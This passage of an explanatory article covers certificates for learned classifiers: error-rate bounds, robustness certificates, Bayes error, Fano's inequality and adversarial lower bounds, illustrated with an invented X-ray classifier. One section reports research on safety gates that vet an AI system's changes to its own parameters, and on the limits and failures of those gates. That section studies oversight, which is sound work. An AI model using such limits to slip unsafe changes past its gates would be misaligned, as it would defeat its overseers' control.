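# Bayesian and information-theoretic limits on certifying learned classifiers

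## What a certificate for a learned classifier says

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label an email "spam" or "not spam", or assign a photograph to one of a thousand kinds of object. Engineers usually use a training algorithm to fit the function to examples with known classes, instead of writing it by hand. The result, often a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers, is too complicated for anyone to check by reading it. A certificate is a guarantee about how a learned classifier behaves, backed by a mathematical argument.

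People wanted certificates for two separate reasons. Statisticians have long asked how well a classifier's score on a finite test predicts its performance on future cases, and *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) collects the answers that are useful in practice. The second reason emerged in the 2010s, when researchers found that imperceptible changes to an image can flip a network's answer. They called the altered inputs adversarial examples. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes the pattern that followed, in which someone proposes a defence and shows that it withstands the known attacks, and then a stronger or merely better-tuned attack weakens it. A proof that no small change can flip the answer would end that cycle, at least for the changes it covers.

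### Samples, distributions and error rates

In an invented example, a company builds a classifier that labels each chest X-ray "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". Its engineers keep 10,000 labelled images out of training, run the finished classifier on them, and count 50 wrong answers.

The images the algorithm learned from are the training sample, and the 10,000 held-out images are the test sample. Every pair of image and label in both samples is assumed to come from the same probability distribution, called the data distribution. Langford calls it D and treats it as unknown. Because D is a distribution over pairs, it allows two X-rays that look the same to have different labels. The examples are also assumed to be independent draws from D, and Langford points out that this is the one thing in the set-up that nobody can verify. Two images of the same patient taken a day apart are not independent,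 for instance, so a careful company would keep only one.

The error rate of a classifier is the probability that it mislabels a fresh draw from a stated distribution. On D this is a fixed number that nobody can observe. The engineers estimate it by the share of errors on the test sample, here 0.5%. The distribution has to be stated because a hospital that buys the product will use it on images from its own patients and machines. Those images and their true labels follow the deployment distribution, which may differ from D.

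Total variation distance, a common measure of how much two distributions differ, is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. If 10% of the images in the company's archive are labeled "pneumonia" and 25% of the hospital's are, the distance is at least 0.15. A single classifier making an error is also an event, so its error rates on two distributions can differ by no more than the total variation distance between them.

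### A proof about one input, a bound on an error rate

A per-input certificate is a proof that the classifier's answer stays the same for every allowed change to one given input. Usually the allowed changes are all those up to some size r, which gives the statement this form:

> For every input x′ whose distance from x is at most r, f(x′) = f(x).

Here f is the classifier, x is the given input and r is the certified radius. The distance might be the square root of the summed squared differences between pixels. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) gives the definition in this form, along with the simplest case for computing the radius, a linear classifier. Such a classifier splits the input space in two with a flat boundary, so the certified radius at x is the distance from x to that boundary. The definition first fixes the classifier, the input and the radius, so "for every" ranges only over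 altered copies of x. It involves no data distribution or correct label and, in this basic form, no probability.

An error-rate certificate is a statement that the error rate on a stated distribution is below a number, at a stated confidence level. Langford's version for a test sample runs, in words:

> For every data distribution D, every classifier c, and every δ between 0 and 1, the error rate of c on D is at most B with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of m independent examples from D.

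Anyone can compute B from m, δ and the count of errors. For the X-ray classifier, B is about 0.63% when δ is 0.05. The confidence level is 1 − δ. The opening words "for every data distribution" make the certificate distribution-free, meaning it is valid for any D, provided the sample was drawn independently from D.

That sentence contains two probabilities, one inside the other. The error rate is a probability over the next patient, and the confidence level is a probability over test samples that the engineers might have drawn.

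"For every classifier" comes before "with probability", so the classifier must be chosen before the sample is drawn. Reversing the order would make the statement false, because it would then claim that, with probability 1 − δ, the same bound holds for all classifiers at once. For any sample, there is a classifier that stores those 10,000 images with their labels and predicts "no pneumonia" for everything else. It makes no errors on the sample but misses almost every later case of pneumonia. Langford describes the correct version as a game in which a learner tries to convince a verifier and must commit to a classifier without knowledge of the test examples.

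### Why neither certificate implies the other

A classifier that labels every image "no pneumonia" has a per-input certificate of unlimited radius at every image, because no change to the image alters the answer. Its error rate equals the share of patients who have pneumonia. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give a randomised example: a classifier that favours the same class with the same average score of 0.75 everywhere will certify every point and still have low accuracy. Brau and colleagues make the general point that a certificate guarantees stability rather than correctness. If a model is confidently wrong at x, the certificate guarantees only that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) notes that "No useful classifier can be robust everywhere." A useful classifier has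 to change its answer somewhere, and inputs close to the change can have only small radii.

Conversely, a classifier can have a tiny error rate but no per-input certificates. An example is an accurate classifier altered to give the opposite answer whenever every pixel value is a rational number. If pixel values vary continuously, a random image meets that condition with probability zero, so the alteration does not change the error rate. But such images lie arbitrarily close to every image, so no input has a certificate with a radius above zero.

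That construction is contrived, but trained networks show a milder form of the same problem. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained a network to distinguish points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. The network made no errors on 20 million random points. But when they searched the spheres for errors, they found them at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. A typical point on the inner sphere therefore cannot have a certificate with a radius much above 0.18, though the experiment does not rule out smaller radii.

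*Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (2026) concerns guarantees over all inputs rather than only those near a given input. It examines when correct answers on a set of examples can prove that a model has learned the intended computation. If the class of candidate models is only slightly richer than necessary, by a single logic gate in the case of circuits, every intended function has exponentially many nearby alternatives, and polynomially many examples may not rule them all out.

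### Certified accuracy

Most papers on per-input certificates report certified accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and that have a certificate at a chosen radius. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) calls it the primary metric in work on training for certificates.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave an early large-scale example using ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes. At a radius of 0.5, their classifier had a certified accuracy of 49% and an ordinary accuracy of 67%. It therefore misclassified about a third of the test images and classified another 18% correctly but without a certificate at that radius. A classifier tuned for a radius of 3.0 had a certified accuracy of 12% at that radius and an ordinary accuracy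 of 44%. Some of the wrong answers may also have had certificates, but certified accuracy includes only correct answers.

Certified accuracy estimates the probability that a fresh input is both correctly labelled and safe from changes up to the radius. It tends to be too low, because a method may fail to find a proof where one exists. Accuracy under attack tends to be too high, because an attack may miss a harmful change. On a given test sample, the true figure therefore lies between the two. Certified accuracy is still a count over a finite sample, so a claim about D also needs an error-rate certificate, with "wrong or uncertified" in place of "wrong". The X-ray classifier made 50 errors, so its certified accuracy could be anything from zero to 99.5%.

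Certified accuracy cannot be checked for a new patient, because it requires the correct label, which the hospital does not have when the image arrives. The hospital can only check whether the certificate exists. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes the standard use, which is to decline to rely on the classifier's answer if there is no certificate.

### Soundness, confidence and vacuous bounds

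A certification method is sound if every certificate it issues is true or, when the method involves chance, if false certificates are no more frequent than the stated confidence level allows. A per-input method is complete if it also finds a certificate whenever the classifier's answer is stable. Cohen and colleagues describe the usual compromise as "sound but incomplete". Such a method issues a certificate only when it proves that no harmful change exists, but it may fail to find a proof even when the answer is stable, so a missing certificate is weak evidence of danger.

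A certifier that is sound on paper can be unsound when implemented. Because computers round numbers, the radius a program prints may be slightly larger than the one the theorem supports, so *Getting a-Round Guarantees* gives the two radii separate names. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* reports faults in both the design and the implementation of earlier certifiers. Error-rate bounds have a similar weakness, since people often tighten them by approximating a quantity they cannot compute, and Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026) observe in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* that the result is no longer a guarantee.

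The confidence level is how often the procedure yields a true statement over repeated samples. If a hundred companies each issued a 95% certificate from their own independent test samples, as many as five of the certificates would be false on average, and readers could not tell which ones from the certificates alone. Saying that this particular classifier's error rate has a 95% chance of being below 0.63% is a different claim, and it requires a prior, which is a probability distribution over possible error rates chosen before seeing the data.

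Certificates also differ in what their confidence refers to. The method of Cohen and colleagues classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most frequent answer, so its per-input certificates hold only with high probability. That probability is over the random noise, not over which patients ended up in the test sample.

A vacuous bound is true but gives no information. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) gives two examples of bounds on the error rate at 95% confidence. With 100 candidate classifiers and 1,000 examples, where the best candidate errs on 26% of the examples, the bound is 0.322, which is informative. For a small neural network that fits its training sample perfectly, a similar calculation gives 13.58, which is vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 1. The bound for that network would still be vacuous with a million examples. Per-input certificates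 can also be vacuous. Every classifier has a certificate of radius zero, and on a digital image, a radius smaller than one step of pixel brightness covers no other image.

### What a hospital would want to know

Guidance for buyers of medical AI gives a fair idea of the questions. Omoumi, Ducarouge and colleagues (2021), in *To buy or not to buy*, drew up a checklist for radiology departments, and *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI* lists what potential users in clinics wished to ask vendors. Put to the company with the X-ray classifier, the questions would run roughly as follows:

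- How often will it be wrong on our patients, and how wide is the confidence interval?
- Did any test images also appear in the training sample?
- Do the test patients resemble ours in age, sex, body weight and how common the disease is?
- Who labelled the images, how experienced were they, and did they see the clinical notes?
- Does the answer hold up on a different machine, or at a different contrast or resolution?
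- Are the 50 errors missed cases or false alarms, and do they fall mainly on one group of patients?
- It has just flagged this patient. Is it right?
- Does the software change after purchase, and what happens when it malfunctions?

The error-rate certificate answers the opening question only if the hospital's patients are like draws from D. A per-input certificate helps with the question about machines only where a new machine alters the image by less than the certified radius. On the question about the flagged patient, Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, consider a pneumonia detector that catches 95% of true cases and clears 90% of healthy patients. They argue that a clinician cannot determine from these figures whether a particular positive result is a true one. Much of the rest is a matter of record-keeping and local checks. In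 *First practice parameter for imaging AI* (2026), the American College of Radiology announced guidance for imaging facilities that covers choice of product, local acceptance testing, and monitoring in use.

### Five things that limit a certificate

If the classes overlap, so that the same X-ray can come from a patient with pneumonia or from one without, every classifier will mislabel some patients. The lowest error rate any classifier can reach is called the Bayes error. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) extends this argument to certified accuracy.

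The sample may be too small to support the claim. Even a perfect score on 10,000 images cannot establish with 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in a million.

The certificate also depends on assumptions about the data distribution that the mathematics does not prove. The main ones are that the test examples are independent draws and that the patients the classifier is used on come from the same distribution.

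Some certificates also depend on a prior. *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (2025) deals with bounds that hold for any prior that is independent of the data used for the certificate, though a poor choice makes them loose. A Bayesian certificate assumes its prior is correct, so a wrong prior can make its conclusion wrong.

Finally, a certificate may prove something other than the property we want. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* cites a widely used public set of medical images in which 80% of the patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube in place. A classifier trained on those images may learn to detect the tube. It could then have a low, sound bound on its error rate over that collection but be of little help with untreated patients.

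## Errors that no classifier can avoid

Suppose 100 patients have identical X-rays, and 40 of them have pneumonia. A classifier must give all 100 images the same label. It makes 60 errors if that label is "pneumonia" and 40 if it is "no pneumonia", so no classifier can make fewer than 40 errors, even with more training data or a larger network.

### The Bayes error

Write p(y | x) for the probability, under the data distribution D, that an input x has the label y. A classifier that answers y at x is wrong with probability 1 − p(y | x). That probability is smallest when y is the most likely class, so for every classifier f and every input x:

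> probability that f errs at x ≥ 1 − (the largest p(y | x) over all classes y).

Averaging both sides over the inputs gives a lower limit on the error rate of f. The classifier that always picks the most likely class reaches this limit, so it is the lowest error rate that any classifier can reach on D, which is called the Bayes error. With two classes, the Bayes error is the average over the inputs of the smaller of the two class probabilities.

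The argument has three premises: f receives only x, the inputs and labels come from D, and an answer is correct when it matches the label. The argument holds however f works, so it also covers a radiologist who sees only the image. An error rate below this limit requires changing one of the premises.

An invented table of 1,000 patients, with only three possible appearances, shows the calculation.

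| X-ray | Patients | Pneumonia | No pneumonia | Best answer | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 800 | 8 | 792 | No pneumonia | 8 |
| Faint shadow | 120 | 48 | 72 | No pneumonia | 48 |
| Dense shadow | 80 | 76 | 4 | Pneumonia | 4 |

The best classifier makes 60 errors in 1,000 images, so the Bayes error is 6%. Most of these errors come from the faint shadows, which are only 12% of the images. A certificate of an error rate below 6% on this distribution would be false for every classifier.

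### Fano's inequality

Information theory gives a related limit in terms of entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. For two classes with probabilities p and 1 − p, the entropy is

> h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

It is 1 bit for a coin flip and 0 when the label is certain. H(Y | X) is the average entropy of the label that remains once the input is known. Fano's inequality relates it to the error rate e of any classifier with K classes:

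> H(Y | X) ≤ h(e) + e log₂(K − 1).

This is because someone who already has the classifier's answer can be told the true label in two steps. The first step is to say whether the answer is wrong, which takes h(e) bits on average. If it is wrong, which happens a fraction e of the time, the second step is to say which of the other K − 1 classes is right, which takes at most log₂(K − 1) bits. The remaining uncertainty about the label is therefore at most h(e) + e log₂(K − 1) bits.

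With two classes the last term is zero, leaving H(Y | X) ≤ h(e). The clear X-rays in the table have an entropy of 0.08 bits and a lowest error rate of 1%. At that error rate, h(e) is 0.01 × 6.64 + 0.99 × 0.0145, or about 0.081 bits. Since h(e) increases with e up to 50%, an error rate much below 1% would make h(e) less than 0.08 bits and violate the inequality.

Fano's limit is exact for a single two-class input, but it can be loose when computed from the average entropy over many inputs. For the whole table, the remaining uncertainty is 0.204 bits, and Fano's inequality gives a minimum error rate of 3.2%, about half the true 6%. The gap arises because the Bayes error also depends on how the uncertainty is spread across inputs. An average of 0.08 bits gives a Bayes error of about 1% if every input is equally uncertain, but 4% if 8% of the inputs are coin flips and the rest are certain. *Bias-Corrected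 Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) therefore uses the exact Bayes error as its main limit and reports Fano's alongside it.

### Discarding information and measuring more

Discarding part of the input cannot lower the Bayes error. If a program shrinks each X-ray before classifying it, the two steps together form a classifier of the original X-ray, so they cannot have a lower error rate than the best classifier of the originals.

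Suppose shrinking the images makes the faint and dense shadows in the table look the same. The merged group has 200 patients, 124 of them with pneumonia, so the best answer is wrong for 76 instead of 52. The Bayes error rises from 6% to 8.4%. Merging the clear images with the faint shadows would not change the Bayes error, because the best answer is the same for both.

A new measurement can lower the Bayes error. Suppose 50 of the 120 patients with faint shadows test positive on a blood test. Of those 50, 44 have pneumonia, as do 4 of the 70 who test negative. Diagnosing these patients by the blood test gives 10 errors instead of 48, and the Bayes error falls to 2.2%. This does not contradict the earlier proof, because the input is now an X-ray and a blood test. Inoshita similarly argues, about recognising emotion in text, that a model with information from outside the text is not a counterexample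 to Fano's inequality.

The 6% limit therefore applies to a task with particular inputs, not to X-rays or pneumonia in general. Letting an adversary alter the inputs also changes the task, which can raise the limit but cannot lower it.

### Uncertainty in the world, the measurement and the labels

If the label is "will develop pneumonia within a month", events after the X-ray may decide it, and no measurement taken at the time of the X-ray removes that uncertainty. A better machine would help if the image is too coarse, and clearer labelling rules might help if radiologists read the same image differently. The Bayes error counts all three kinds of uncertainty together because its formula contains only p(y | x).

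When the labels come from people, Inoshita defines p(y | x) as the probability that a randomly chosen labeller gives the label y. This probability depends on who the labellers are, their instructions, the context they have and the labels they can choose from. Some disagreement comes from carelessness. For irony detection, Inoshita estimated that the lowest possible error rate was between 21% and 26%, but the low-end estimate was 14% after a correction for labelling noise. Expert checking does not necessarily remove bad labels. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports severe errors in roughly 1–4% of class labels in several image collections, both in the original labels and in the versions that people had since validated.

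Suppose a company certifies 99.9% accuracy on a task where two randomly chosen experts disagree on 1% of the images. If "correct" means matching a randomly chosen expert, the certificate is false. On an image where a minority share m of experts dissents, two experts disagree with probability 2m(1 − m), which lies between m and 2m. The Bayes error is the average of m over all images, so it is between 0.5% and 1%, and no classifier can achieve the certified error rate of 0.1%.

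The certificate could be true if the correct label is defined differently. The labels might be majority votes, in which case a different panel could reverse some of the contested ones. They might all come from one radiologist whose habits the classifier has learned. If they come from a laboratory test, disagreement among experts doesn't limit the classifier's accuracy, because the classifier may get more information from the image than the experts do. The 99.9% is hard to interpret until the company says where the labels came from.

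### Estimating the limit

Nobody can observe p(y | x) directly. Many estimation methods use images with one label each, so they must assume something about how the probabilities vary between similar images. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (Ishida, Yamane and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for two classes that needs only soft labels, not the images. A soft label is the probability c that an input belongs to the first class. The method estimates the Bayes error by averaging the smaller of c and 1 − c over the inputs. With exact soft labels for 10,000 independently drawn inputs, the estimate is within 0.68 percentage points of the Bayes error at 95% confidence, however complicated the images are.

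In practice, the soft labels are the shares of people who chose each class. CIFAR-10H, for example, adds labels from about 50 people for each of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. Ishida and colleagues split the ten classes into two groups in four different ways, such as animals versus artefacts, and compared the estimated Bayes error with the test errors of real networks. In all four groupings, a Vision Transformer, a common type of image network, had a test error below the estimate, so it appeared to have beaten the best possible classifier.

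An error rate below the Bayes error can be a sign that a model has overfitted to its test set, so the network was also tested on two other sets of images. Its error rose slightly when test images that duplicated training images were replaced, and much more on a newly collected test set, but it stayed below the estimated Bayes error both times.

The discrepancy came from the labels. The makers of CIFAR-10 found images by searching for the name of a class, shrank them, and then asked people to filter out the mistakes. The CIFAR-10H labellers had to choose among ten classes from the shrunken image alone, so they were less certain. When Ishida and colleagues drew new test labels from the CIFAR-10H votes, the Vision Transformer's error was at or slightly above the estimated limit. That limit applied to predicting what a person would say about the small image, not to predicting the original labels.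 On the original labels, the network made about 5 errors in 10,000 when separating animals from artefacts, which suggests that the small images contain nearly all the information needed, even though people struggle to extract it.

Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration*, ruled out another explanation for the estimate being too high, that 50 votes per image are too few. Using vote shares biases the estimate only downwards. If people are evenly split on an image, a sample of 50 votes will usually be somewhat lopsided, so the minority share will average less than one half.

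They also showed that the bias is much smaller than the earlier theory allowed. It is inversely proportional to the number of votes for images on which people mostly agree, and to the square root of that number for evenly split ones. For CIFAR-10H, the earlier bound was a vacuous 55.7 percentage points, and the new one is 0.276. This assumes that the Bayes error is at most 0.05%, the Vision Transformer's error on the original labels. That assumption is doubtful for the CIFAR-10H votes, which point to a higher Bayes error. If the Bayes error were 0.5%, the same formula would give a bound of about 0.95 percentage points.

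Ushio and colleagues showed that calibrating unreliable soft labels is not enough to guarantee an accurate estimate of the Bayes error. Calibration means that, for example, about 80% of inputs with a soft label of 0.8 belong to the first class. If two equally common classes never overlap and every input has a soft label of 0.5, the labels are perfectly calibrated, since half the inputs belong to each class. But the estimated Bayes error is 50%, when the true error is zero.

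Isotonic calibration can correct soft labels from labellers who are too timid or too confident. It needs one ordinary label per input as well as the soft label. It sorts the inputs by soft label and then finds the non-decreasing sequence of probabilities that best fits the ordinary labels. If the soft labels rank the inputs correctly, the resulting estimate approaches the Bayes error as the sample grows. On CIFAR-10, this and several other calibration methods brought the estimate down to a plausible level. On a collection of clothing images, one of the other methods gave an estimate well above a real network's error.

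The true Bayes error is unknown for real data, so Ushio and colleagues compared the methods by adding known amounts of label noise. Replacing a fraction ρ of the labels with coin flips changes the Bayes error from b to ρ/2 + (1 − ρ)b, and a good estimate should change accordingly. Isotonic calibration was among the best methods on most of their datasets.

With few labellers, the estimated limit can be very uncertain. In Inoshita's study of texts labelled for emotion by an average of 3.4 people each, the estimated Bayes error for seven classes ranged from 25.8% to 39.1% depending on the statistical method. A real classifier had an error rate of 38.8%, so it could be far from the limit or already at it. The only claim that passed all of Inoshita's checks was that about a third or more of the classifier's errors were unavoidable.

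### Overlap in a safety gate

The Bayes error counts all mistakes equally. In the pneumonia table, the classifier with the lowest error rate misses 56 of the 132 patients who have the disease. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2026) estimates the limit for other measures, including the balanced error rate, which averages the error rates of the two classes. The best classifier by that measure also labels faint shadows as pneumonia. It misses only 8 patients but raises the number of false alarms from 4 to 76. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) gives a corresponding formula for mistakes that are weighted unequally.

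When classes overlap, reducing one kind of mistake eventually increases the other. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson worked out the best trade-off in 1933. For a gate that accepts or rejects proposed changes to a system, the false acceptance rate δ is the share of unsafe changes it accepts, and the true acceptance rate is the share of safe changes it accepts. For a given δ, the gate with the highest true acceptance rate ranks inputs by how much more likely they are under safe changes than under unsafe ones, then accepts the highest-ranked inputs until its false acceptance rate reaches δ. Any other choice replaces some of these inputs with ones that add fewer safe changes for the same share of unsafe ones.

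Suppose the gate receives one normally distributed score for each change, and safe changes score one standard deviation higher on average than unsafe ones. If the gate may accept 5% of unsafe changes, it can accept at most 26% of safe ones. If it may accept only 1% of unsafe changes, the maximum is 9.2%, and if it may accept only one in a million, the maximum is 0.0087%.

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, applies this trade-off to an AI system that repeatedly proposes changes to its own parameters. Scrivens asks for two things over an unlimited number of steps: the false acceptance rates must add up to a finite total, and the true acceptance rates must add up to infinity, so that improvement never stops. The main theorem proves that no classifier can achieve both under these assumptions:

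- Safe and unsafe changes overlap in the features the classifier receives, and neither distribution changes over time.
- The ratio between the two distributions is not too extreme, in a sense the theorem makes precise.
- The false acceptance rate at step n is at most c/nᵖ, for some constant c and some p greater than 1.

The proof first bounds the true acceptance rate by a constant times δ raised to a power less than 1. In the bell-curve example, one such bound is 2.72 × δ^(2/3). If δ is 1/n² at step n, the bound is 2.72/n^(4/3), and the sum of these bounds over all steps is finite. The third assumption matters because δ can shrink more slowly, for example as 1/(n ln² n), and still have a finite total. Scrivens notes that the best classifier may then meet both conditions.

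A second result limits how many safe proposals a classifier can accept over a fixed number of steps. In the bell-curve example, suppose the false acceptance rates add up to 1, which means one expected false acceptance if every proposal were unsafe. If every proposal were safe, the best classifier would accept about 9 of 100, 33 of 10,000 and 87 of a million. The limit depends heavily on how much the scores of safe and unsafe proposals overlap. With 500 steps and the same total risk, it is 4.3 acceptances when the average scores differ by half a standard deviation, and 95 when they differ by two.

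Scrivens contrasts the 87 acceptances with about 500,000 for a gate based on proof. That gate starts from a robot controller that a safety check has shown to stay at least a distance m from every obstacle in a fixed set of scenarios. If changing the controller's parameters by a distance d moves its path by at most L × d, then every controller within m/L of the original is also safe in those scenarios. The gate accepts exactly those controllers, so its false acceptance rate is zero.

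The figure of 500,000 assumes that the gate accepts half of all proposals, which it does only when the changes are very small. Scrivens (2026), in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, tested a controller with 240 parameters. The proof-based gate accepted all 500 random changes when each parameter typically moved by 0.00033. For changes of 0.01, the size used to test classifiers on the same controller, its acceptance rate is below one in a million. To move further, the system must repeat the resource-intensive safety check from a new starting point.

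The zero also depends on a correct value of L. Scrivens could prove an upper limit on L for controllers with up to 17,408 parameters, but used estimates in the tests on language models and in five runs with a simulated robot arm and obstacles. In one of those runs, the gate accepted 6 unsafe changes in 400 checks.

The classifier in the theorem receives a short list of features computed from the parameters, while the proof-based gate reads every parameter. In this set-up, a controller's parameters fully determine whether it is safe, so the Bayes error given all of them is zero. The overlap appears only when the features discard information. Some classifiers in the experiments, including a network that fitted its 1,000 training examples perfectly, received all 240 parameters and still accepted unsafe changes. A perfect rule exists for that input, so overlap cannot explain those failures; the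 classifiers had not learned the rule from 1,000 examples.

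## The lowest possible error when inputs may be altered

The Bayes error assumes that the classifier receives each input exactly as it was drawn. Per-input certificates are meant for a harsher setting, in which an adversary may alter the input first. The least robust error is the lowest error rate that any classifier can reach in that setting. If the adversary may move an input x by a distance of at most ε, called the budget, the least robust error is

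> R*(ε) = the minimum, over all classifiers f, of the probability that f(x′) ≠ y for some x′ within ε of x.

The pair (x, y) comes from D, and the correct label remains y whatever the adversary does to x. When the budget ε is zero, R* is the Bayes error. A larger budget gives the adversary more options and removes none, so R* never falls as ε grows.

An input counts towards certified accuracy at radius ε only if no change within that radius can make the classifier wrong. So no classifier can have a certified accuracy on D above 1 − R*(ε), where R*(ε) is the lowest possible error at that radius, however good the method for finding proofs. If R* is 5% at some radius, a claim of 97% certified accuracy on D at that radius is false.

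### When two inputs can become the same input

Suppose the adversary can alter an X-ray of a patient with pneumonia and an X-ray of a healthy patient so that both become the same third image. The classifier gives that image one label, which is wrong for one of the two patients. Choosing the label at random does not help, because the chances of error for the two patients still add up to 100%.

To get an error rate from this, we count such pairs without using any image twice. Say that two images clash if the adversary can make them identical, and suppose there are five pneumonia X-rays and five healthy ones. One pneumonia image clashes with three healthy ones, and a second pneumonia image clashes with a fourth healthy one. There are four clashing pairs, but we can pick at most two without reusing an image, so the argument guarantees only two errors.

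A classifier can also limit the errors to two. It answers "no pneumonia" for every image the adversary can make from a healthy image, and so gets the two pneumonia images that overlap with healthy ones wrong. It answers "pneumonia" for every image the adversary can make from the other three pneumonia images, none of which can be altered into an image that could also come from a healthy one. The lowest possible robust error on these ten images is therefore exactly 20%.

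Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, proved that the best pairing gives the exact minimum for any two equally common classes, under mild technical conditions. Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as cheaply as possible. In this case, moving an input of one class onto an input of the other is free if the two clash and costs 1 if they do not. If C(ε) is the lowest average cost of moving one whole class onto the other, then

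> R*(ε) = ½ × (1 − C(ε)).

For the ten X-rays, three of the five moves cost 1, so C is 0.6 and R* is 20%. With a budget of zero, only identical inputs clash, so C is the total variation distance between the two classes and the formula gives the Bayes error.

Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, found a simpler proof for budgets measured as a distance, where two inputs clash if they are at most 2ε apart and can both be changed into the same input halfway between them. Let A be the set of images that a classifier labels "pneumonia". The classifier withstands the adversary on pneumonia images that lie more than ε inside A, and it fails on healthy images within ε of A. Any healthy image within 2ε of one of those pneumonia images is also within ε of A, so the classifier can do well only if some set of pneumonia images has few healthy images within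 2ε of it. Strassen's theorem shows that this imbalance between pneumonia images and nearby healthy ones also determines how many pneumonia images must go without a healthy partner in the best pairing. Pydi and Jog also show that, for classes of bounded extent, R* reaches 50%, the error rate of a coin flip, exactly when the whole of one class can be paired with clashing inputs from the other.

Some alterations, such as erasing pixels, do not correspond to any distance. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) extends the lower limit to these alterations, although in general the true minimum error may be higher than the limit. For distance-based budgets, the limit equals the true minimum if there is always a point halfway between any two inputs. Digital images can lack such a point. For example, if two images differ by three brightness steps in a single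 pixel, no image is 1.5 steps from both.

The theorem also covers only two classes. If the adversary can turn three images from three classes into the same image, any classifier gets two of them wrong, but counting pairs that share no image guarantees only one error. With more than two classes, the pairing argument still gives a valid lower limit, but that limit may be below the lowest possible error.

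### Two bell curves

Suppose each input is a single number and two equally common classes follow bell curves with standard deviation 1, centred on −2 and 2. The best classifier puts its boundary at 0. It errs when an input falls more than two standard deviations from the centre of its class towards the other class, which happens 2.3% of the time.

With a budget of 0.5, the adversary can move every input in the upper class down by 0.5 and every input in the lower class up by 0.5. The curves are then centred on −1.5 and 1.5, and they overlap so much that every classifier errs at least 6.7% of the time. With the boundary at 0, no allowed change can raise the error above 6.7%, because the adversary can only cause errors on upper-class inputs below 0.5 and lower-class inputs above −0.5, which make up 6.7% of the total. This is therefore the lowest error that any classifier can guarantee.

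For a budget ε of up to 2, the lowest possible robust error is Q(2 − ε), where Q(t) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve exceeds t. A budget of 1 gives 15.9%. A budget of 2 lets the adversary move the curves on top of each other, so the minimum is 50%.

Bhagoji and colleagues solved the same problem for inputs with many features. If the adversary's distance matches the spread of the data, the same formula holds, with 2 replaced by the distance from each class average to the midpoint, and the best classifier is the same for every budget. Otherwise, the best classifier depends on the budget.

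For example, suppose an input has one strong feature, with class averages of −2 and 2, and 100 weak ones, with class averages of −0.2 and 0.2. All the features are independent with standard deviation 1, and the adversary may shift each of them by up to 0.2. A classifier that makes the best use of all 101 features has an ordinary error rate of 0.23%, but the adversary can raise it to about 10%. If the classifier ignores the weak features, its ordinary error rate is 2.3%, and the adversary can raise it to only 3.6%.

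The lowest possible robust error is 3.6%. The weak features cannot lower it, because the adversary can erase the difference between the classes in each of them. They are still useful when there is no adversary, so a buyer has to choose between the two classifiers, because no classifier achieves both 0.23% error without an adversary and 3.6% error with one.

### Pairing real images

Nobody knows the distribution that photographs come from, so researchers have applied the theorem to samples. Bhagoji and colleagues took 2,000 training images from each of two classes in each of three datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). They measured the Euclidean distance between the pixel values of every image in one class and every image in the other. They then used a matching algorithm to find the largest set of pairs at most 2ε apart in which no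 image appears twice.

Networks trained on attacked images always had a higher error than this minimum, and the gap grew with the budget, especially on CIFAR-10. The training no longer converged above a budget of 1.5 on CIFAR-10, 3.8 on MNIST and 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST. Yet the CIFAR-10 classes were the furthest apart, in that the adversary needed a much larger budget there to raise the minimum to 50%. Clashes between the sampled images therefore do not explain why the networks did so badly on CIFAR-10.

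Most work on CIFAR-10 uses a different budget, which allows every colour value in the image to change by up to ε. Each value has 256 levels, so a budget of 40/255 allows changes of up to 40 steps. Pydi and Jog found that the minimum error for separating cats from dogs was still zero at this budget, because no cat in the sample could be altered into the same image as a dog.

A minimum error of zero on a sample is weak evidence that the minimum on D is also zero. The sample minimum is on average no higher than R*, because the best classifier for D is also available for the sample, and another classifier may happen to fit the sample better. For example, if the budget is zero and no two X-rays in a sample are identical, none of them clash, so the sample minimum is zero even if the Bayes error of D is 40%.

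Distances between sampled points can also be much larger than the distance between the classes. Gilmer and colleagues used two spheres in 500 dimensions that are 0.3 apart, but a random point on one is typically about 1.64 from a random point on the other. Pydi and Jog themselves warn that the lowest possible error for the true distribution of images may be above zero at large budgets.

### Blurring the distribution

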